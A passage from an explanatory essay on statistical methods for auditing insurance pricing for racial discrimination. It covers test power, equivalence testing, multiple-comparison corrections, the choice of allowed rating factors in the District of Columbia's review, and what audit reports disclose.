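If a group of 100 applicants has a true 15% chance of being declined, compared with 10% for everyone else, a standard test at the 5% level gives a significant result only when the insurer declines about 17 or more of them. That happens only 33% of the time. Other standard versions of the test give slightly different figures, mostly between 30% and 40%, but the test usually misses a gap that raises the group's risk of being declined by half.

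The Colorado Division of Insurance's 2023 draft would have ended testing when a difference was not statistically significant, although it treated a difference of five percentage points as large enough to investigate. An insurer with few minority applicants would therefore usually have passed even with a five-point gap.

A test's power is the chance that it detects a real gap. Auditors can calculate power before they see any results. They can also choose a power, usually 80%, and calculate the minimum detectable gap, which is the smallest gap that the test would detect that often. The following figures again assume a 10% refusal rate in a very large comparison group.

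| Applicants in the smaller group | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9 points |
| 400 | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.9 points |

An auditor needs a little over 300 applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap. An auditor who has only 100 should write that the test could reliably detect only a rise from 10% to about 19%. Readers can then see that "no significant difference" does not rule out a smaller gap, even one of several points.

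Ferrara and colleagues replace fixed thresholds with significance tests so that the result depends on the size of the group. This prevents false alarms about small groups. But in a test on a million policies, a gap of a few dollars will be statistically significant, so a regulator cannot tell from significance alone whether a gap is worth acting on.

### Showing that a gap is small

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is at least as large as a chosen tolerance, and the insurer passes only if the data show otherwise. The statistician Donald Schuirmann developed the usual version in 1987 to decide whether two drugs act in nearly the same way. It consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction of the gap. At the 5% level, the insurer passes both exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the tolerance.

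*Fairness Testing for Insurance Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026), written for Australia's Actuaries Institute, adapts this to insurance audits. It argues that existing guidance tells insurers which statistics to compute but not how to get from a statistic to a verdict. Under its protocol, an insurer passes if the interval is inside the tolerance and fails if it is outside. If the interval crosses the boundary or is too wide to decide, the verdict is "insufficient information", which "does not constitute a pass". By this rule, the insurer with 320 refusals in the table would need further investigation, even though a gap clearly exists.

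Passing an equivalence test takes a lot of data. In the example with 100 applicants and a five-point tolerance, the insurer would pass only if it declined exactly ten, because the usual confidence interval extends past the tolerance if it declined nine or eleven. Even an insurer with no gap would pass only about 13% of the time.

For prices, Huang and Hooker give a formula for the number of customers needed:

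n ≥ 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ (δ − |Δ|)².

Here σ is the typical variation in premiums after the allowed factors are held constant, δ is the tolerance, and Δ is the gap the auditor expects. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of passing, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.84. If the groups are equally large, n is the number in each.

Suppose premiums have a standard deviation of $400 and the tolerance is $35, which is 5% of white drivers' average premium in the District. If the true gap is $20, the auditor needs about 8,800 customers per group for an 80% chance of passing. If the true gap is zero, the auditor needs about 2,200. The formula gives only about 1,600 in that case, which leaves a 60% chance of passing because the interval can extend past the tolerance on either side.

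#### Thirty-four insurers in Illinois

Huang and Hooker tried their protocol on public data for 34 Illinois auto insurers, collected by the news organisation ProPublica. The data contain quotes for one standard driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, in 923 ZIP codes. They compared the 104 ZIP codes where most residents are not white with the others, holding constant average claims payments and whether the ZIP code was in Chicago. All 34 insurers failed the audit. They charged between $34 and $158 a year more in the minority ZIP codes.

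Huang and Hooker describe every failure as substantial, but they required insurers to meet two tolerances, and one was stricter than the other. The first allowed a gap of up to 5% of the average premium, or $18.51. The second, borrowed from US employment practice, allowed a price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. Their detailed results show that for 17 insurers, the whole interval fell within the ratio limits. These insurers, who account for half the verdicts, failed only because of the 5% rule and would have passed if the regulator had chosen the ratio alone.

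These results illustrate the method but do not establish that any insurer discriminates. They compare areas rather than individuals, so they are open to the ecological fallacy. The claims data are averages across all insurers in each ZIP code, not each company's own experience, and they cover 2012 to 2014, while the quotes date from 2017.

A companion paper, *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026), shows that the interval can also be wrong. Standard formulas for the margin of error assume that part of each price is random. But a pricing algorithm gives the same customer the same price every time, and what looks random is the mismatch between the auditor's simple regression and the insurer's complicated formula. Correcting for this in the Illinois data made some margins of error larger and others smaller, by a factor of up to 2.6.

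The correction mattered most in a test for proxies like the one in Colorado's draft, which compares a variable's coefficient in regressions with and without race. The usual formula treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices, and with it the test flagged none of the 34 insurers. With the corrected formula, the shift was significant at all 34 and large enough to flag at 16. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, an account of a talk by Huang, says that these 16 "met both fairness criteria", which a reader could easily take to mean that they passed. The correction makes the size of the shift more certain, but the test has the same flaw as Colorado's, because it examines prices instead of claims costs.

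### Testing many groups at once

Suppose an auditor tests four groups on five outcomes, such as approval, price and the time taken to pay a claim. If the 20 tests are independent and each is run at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when the insurer treats everyone alike. Reporting only the significant result would mislead readers, even if the calculation is correct.

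The Holm–Bonferroni method limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, the next at most 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. Huang and Hooker accept either method, as long as the auditor chooses it before collecting data.

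Both methods make real gaps harder to find. For the group of 100 applicants with a true refusal rate of 15%, the stricter cut-off of 0.0025 reduces the chance of detection from about one in three to roughly one in ten. An auditor can limit this loss by naming a few main comparisons in advance and labelling the rest exploratory.

The correction is less necessary when the auditor claims that every group is within the tolerance. If one group is actually outside it, the auditor will wrongly make this claim only if that group passes its own equivalence test, and the chance of this is already at most 5%. Huang and Hooker apply a correction here too, which makes it harder than necessary for a fair insurer to pass.

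### How the choice of allowed factors changes the finding

Holding a factor constant can remove a gap, as it did with mileage and credit for the invented auto insurer at the start, but it can also create one. Suppose groups A and B both pay $400 on average. In group A, half the customers drive a little and pay $300, and half drive a lot and pay $500. In group B, three-quarters drive a little and pay $350, and a quarter drive a lot and pay $550. The raw gap is zero, but group B pays $50 more than group A at the same mileage.

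In the District, DISB described three ways for a factor to qualify:

- There is a "rational explanation" for its link to losses that an ordinary customer could understand, such as a driving record.
- It is unlikely to be strongly correlated with race, such as sex.
- It passes a balancing test, meaning that its value for predicting claims outweighs its role as a proxy for race.

DISB had not yet designed the balancing test, so the $271 reflects only the first two routes. The figure would probably have been smaller if credit scores and homeowner discounts had been allowed factors, but DISB doubts that these have a rational explanation. An insurers' representative told Congress that credit scores were directly connected to hard braking and acceleration. DISB would allow braking itself as a factor, but would require insurers that use a stand-in for braking to apply the balancing test.

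An audit can also measure factors too crudely. DISB sorted driving records into three categories, so a driver with one speeding ticket and a driver with three at-fault accidents could be in the same category. The American Academy of Actuaries pointed out that insurers usually add a surcharge for each event. It also listed missing factors such as deductibles, annual mileage and the type of vehicle. Some of the $271 may therefore reflect differences in driving records and coverage that DISB accepted as legitimate but did not fully measure.

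In January 2026, DISB proposed using its routes as three "sieves". The first would allow factors with a rational explanation, the second would keep certain factors that insurers had historically used, and the third would be the balancing test. Legal Aid DC (2026), which represents low-income residents, opposed the exemption for historical factors, arguing that long use could preserve past discrimination. It also questioned claim history, because people with little money may report more of their losses. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) agreed that DISB should test every variable, but because it thought that exempting intuitive factors would be subjective and let interested parties influence the list.

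The balancing test would divide how much a factor improves the prediction of risk by how much of the racial gap it explains. NAMIC (2026) objected that the result could depend on the order in which DISB tested the factors. This is a serious problem. For example, an insurer charges $100 extra for poor credit and another $100 for renting a home.

| Customer type | Extra charge | Group A | Group B |
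|---|---|---|---|
| Good credit, homeowner | $0 | 70% | 30% |
| Good credit, renter | $100 | 5% | 5% |
| Poor credit, homeowner | $100 | 5% | 5% |
| Poor credit, renter | $200 | 20% | 60% |

Group B pays $80 more on average. If the auditor holds credit constant first, the gap falls to about $10, and renting explains the rest. If the auditor holds renting constant first, renting explains about $70 and credit only $10. The insurer's prices are the same in both cases, but whichever factor the auditor tests first appears to account for most of the gap.

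NAMIC also complained that the proposal did not define the gap, the method for inferring race or a passing score. The Academy found the ratio hard to interpret because its two parts measure different things, and suggested weighing them side by side. That would make the judgement visible, though regulators could still disagree about it. An auditor can report the gap under several sets of allowed factors, as DISB did when it reported gaps of $326, $295 and $271, and should explain why each set includes the factors it does.

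### What an audit report must disclose

A reader needs enough information to tell whether another equally reasonable method would have changed the conclusion. DISB disclosed more than most auditors do, but its report still omits some of this information.

| What readers need | What DISB published |
|---|---|
| Source of the attribute | BIFSG, with each driver assigned to the most probable group |
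| Accuracy on these customers | No comparison with self-declared race |
| Coverage | One-vehicle, one-driver policies; a census block for 303,260 of 322,329 addresses |
| Missing groups | American Indian, multiracial and other drivers, under 1% of records, omitted from the charts |
| Allowed factors | A list with reasons, but the text is inconsistent about which four reduced the gap to $295 |
| Margin of error | None in the text for the $326 or the $271 |
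| Results under other methods | A check using the logarithm of premiums, which gave similar results; no check using probability weights |

The address match rate was 94%. When an address had no match, ORCAA inferred race from names alone, so those drivers stayed in the study with less reliable labels. BIFSG rarely identifies American Indian and multiracial people, so their small share of the records does not show that there were few of them. An auditor can accurately describe these omitted groups as "not testable by this method".

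Chance probably adds little error to the District's figures because DISB had so many policies. Errors in the inferred race labels matter more. In North Carolina, such errors exaggerated the Black-white gap, largely because premiums depended on location. The District forbids insurers to price by territory, so this should be less of a problem there, but credit and other factors may still differ between neighbourhoods. DISB could have rerun the analysis with probability weights and reported both results. It could also have collected self-declared race from a sample of drivers.

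An auditor should also disclose whether the records represent people or transactions. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes medical data in which one group's 31 records came from 24 patients. Insurance files have the same problem when one driver renews several times. Treating each renewal as a new person makes the margin of error too small.

A computer's numerical settings can change the result of an audit. *Same Model, Different People* describes an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.05 and a measured gap of 0.039. The model passed at high numerical precision, with a p-value of 0.0012, but did not pass under different numerical settings, with a p-value of 0.089. This is more likely to affect large AI models than ordinary pricing formulas, but an auditor can easily record the settings.

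Colorado's draft listed useful disclosures. It would have required insurers to report how many applications they received and how many they tested, the reason for each exclusion, the share of applicants in each inferred group, the factors held constant, and the name and version of every model. It did not require margins of error or results from other methods. Huang and Hooker would add the original audit plan, every test performed, and a record of failed quote requests, since failing more often for one group may itself be a way of treating that group worse.

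The report should state how many cells the auditor suppressed and why, and it should distinguish suppressed figures from missing ones. In the earlier example of three refusals in the North, the auditor knew the number and withheld it. A reader who sees only a blank might conclude that the insurer had no data.

For the District, a truthful summary could read as follows:

> Among one-vehicle, one-driver policies, drivers whom BIFSG classified as Black paid $326 a year more on average than those it classified as white. The difference was $271 after we accounted for the factors listed. Average losses also differed, and in the policies we could compare, they differed by more than premiums did. We did not have data on credit scores or home ownership, and we did not set a limit on how large a gap would be acceptable.

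### Do inconclusive findings give insurers an escape?

Consumer advocates could reasonably object that "inconclusive" is a convenient answer for an insurer. A company could collect little data on race, divide its customers into tiny groups, and report every year that it had found no conclusive evidence of discrimination. This would be easier with smaller minorities.

Huang and Hooker propose putting the burden of proof on the insurer. If an insurer passes only by showing that the gap is small, collecting less data no longer helps it pass. But a fair insurer with few minority customers may never be able to prove that its gap is small. Huang and Hooker acknowledge that without enough data such an audit is biased towards failure, and they recommend using failures to direct further investigation instead of triggering penalties.

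The American Academy of Actuaries wants DISB to test rating variables centrally, using industry-wide data, rather than leave testing to each insurer, partly because small insurers have too few customers for reliable results. This would prevent companies from choosing a convenient method and would provide larger samples of smaller groups. But an industry average can hide one bad insurer. According to DISB's *Initiative to Evaluate Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, the department promised not to publish any company's data, so consumers cannot tell from the examination which insurers had the largest gaps.

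A regulator can combine these approaches by attaching obligations to an inconclusive finding. The insurer would have to publish its minimum detectable gap, say how many more customers or answers it needs, and collect them by a deadline. If the insurer is too small to do this alone, the regulator could pool several years of its data or include it in a central test. An insurer that could have asked customers their race and chose not to would have a weaker excuse for an inconclusive finding than one with only 40 minority applicants.

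An inconclusive result does not justify a finding of discrimination. With 15 refusals among 100 applicants, the insurer may be declining the group twice as often as everyone else or no more often. The auditor can truthfully report that range, and the regulator can still require the insurer to narrow it.
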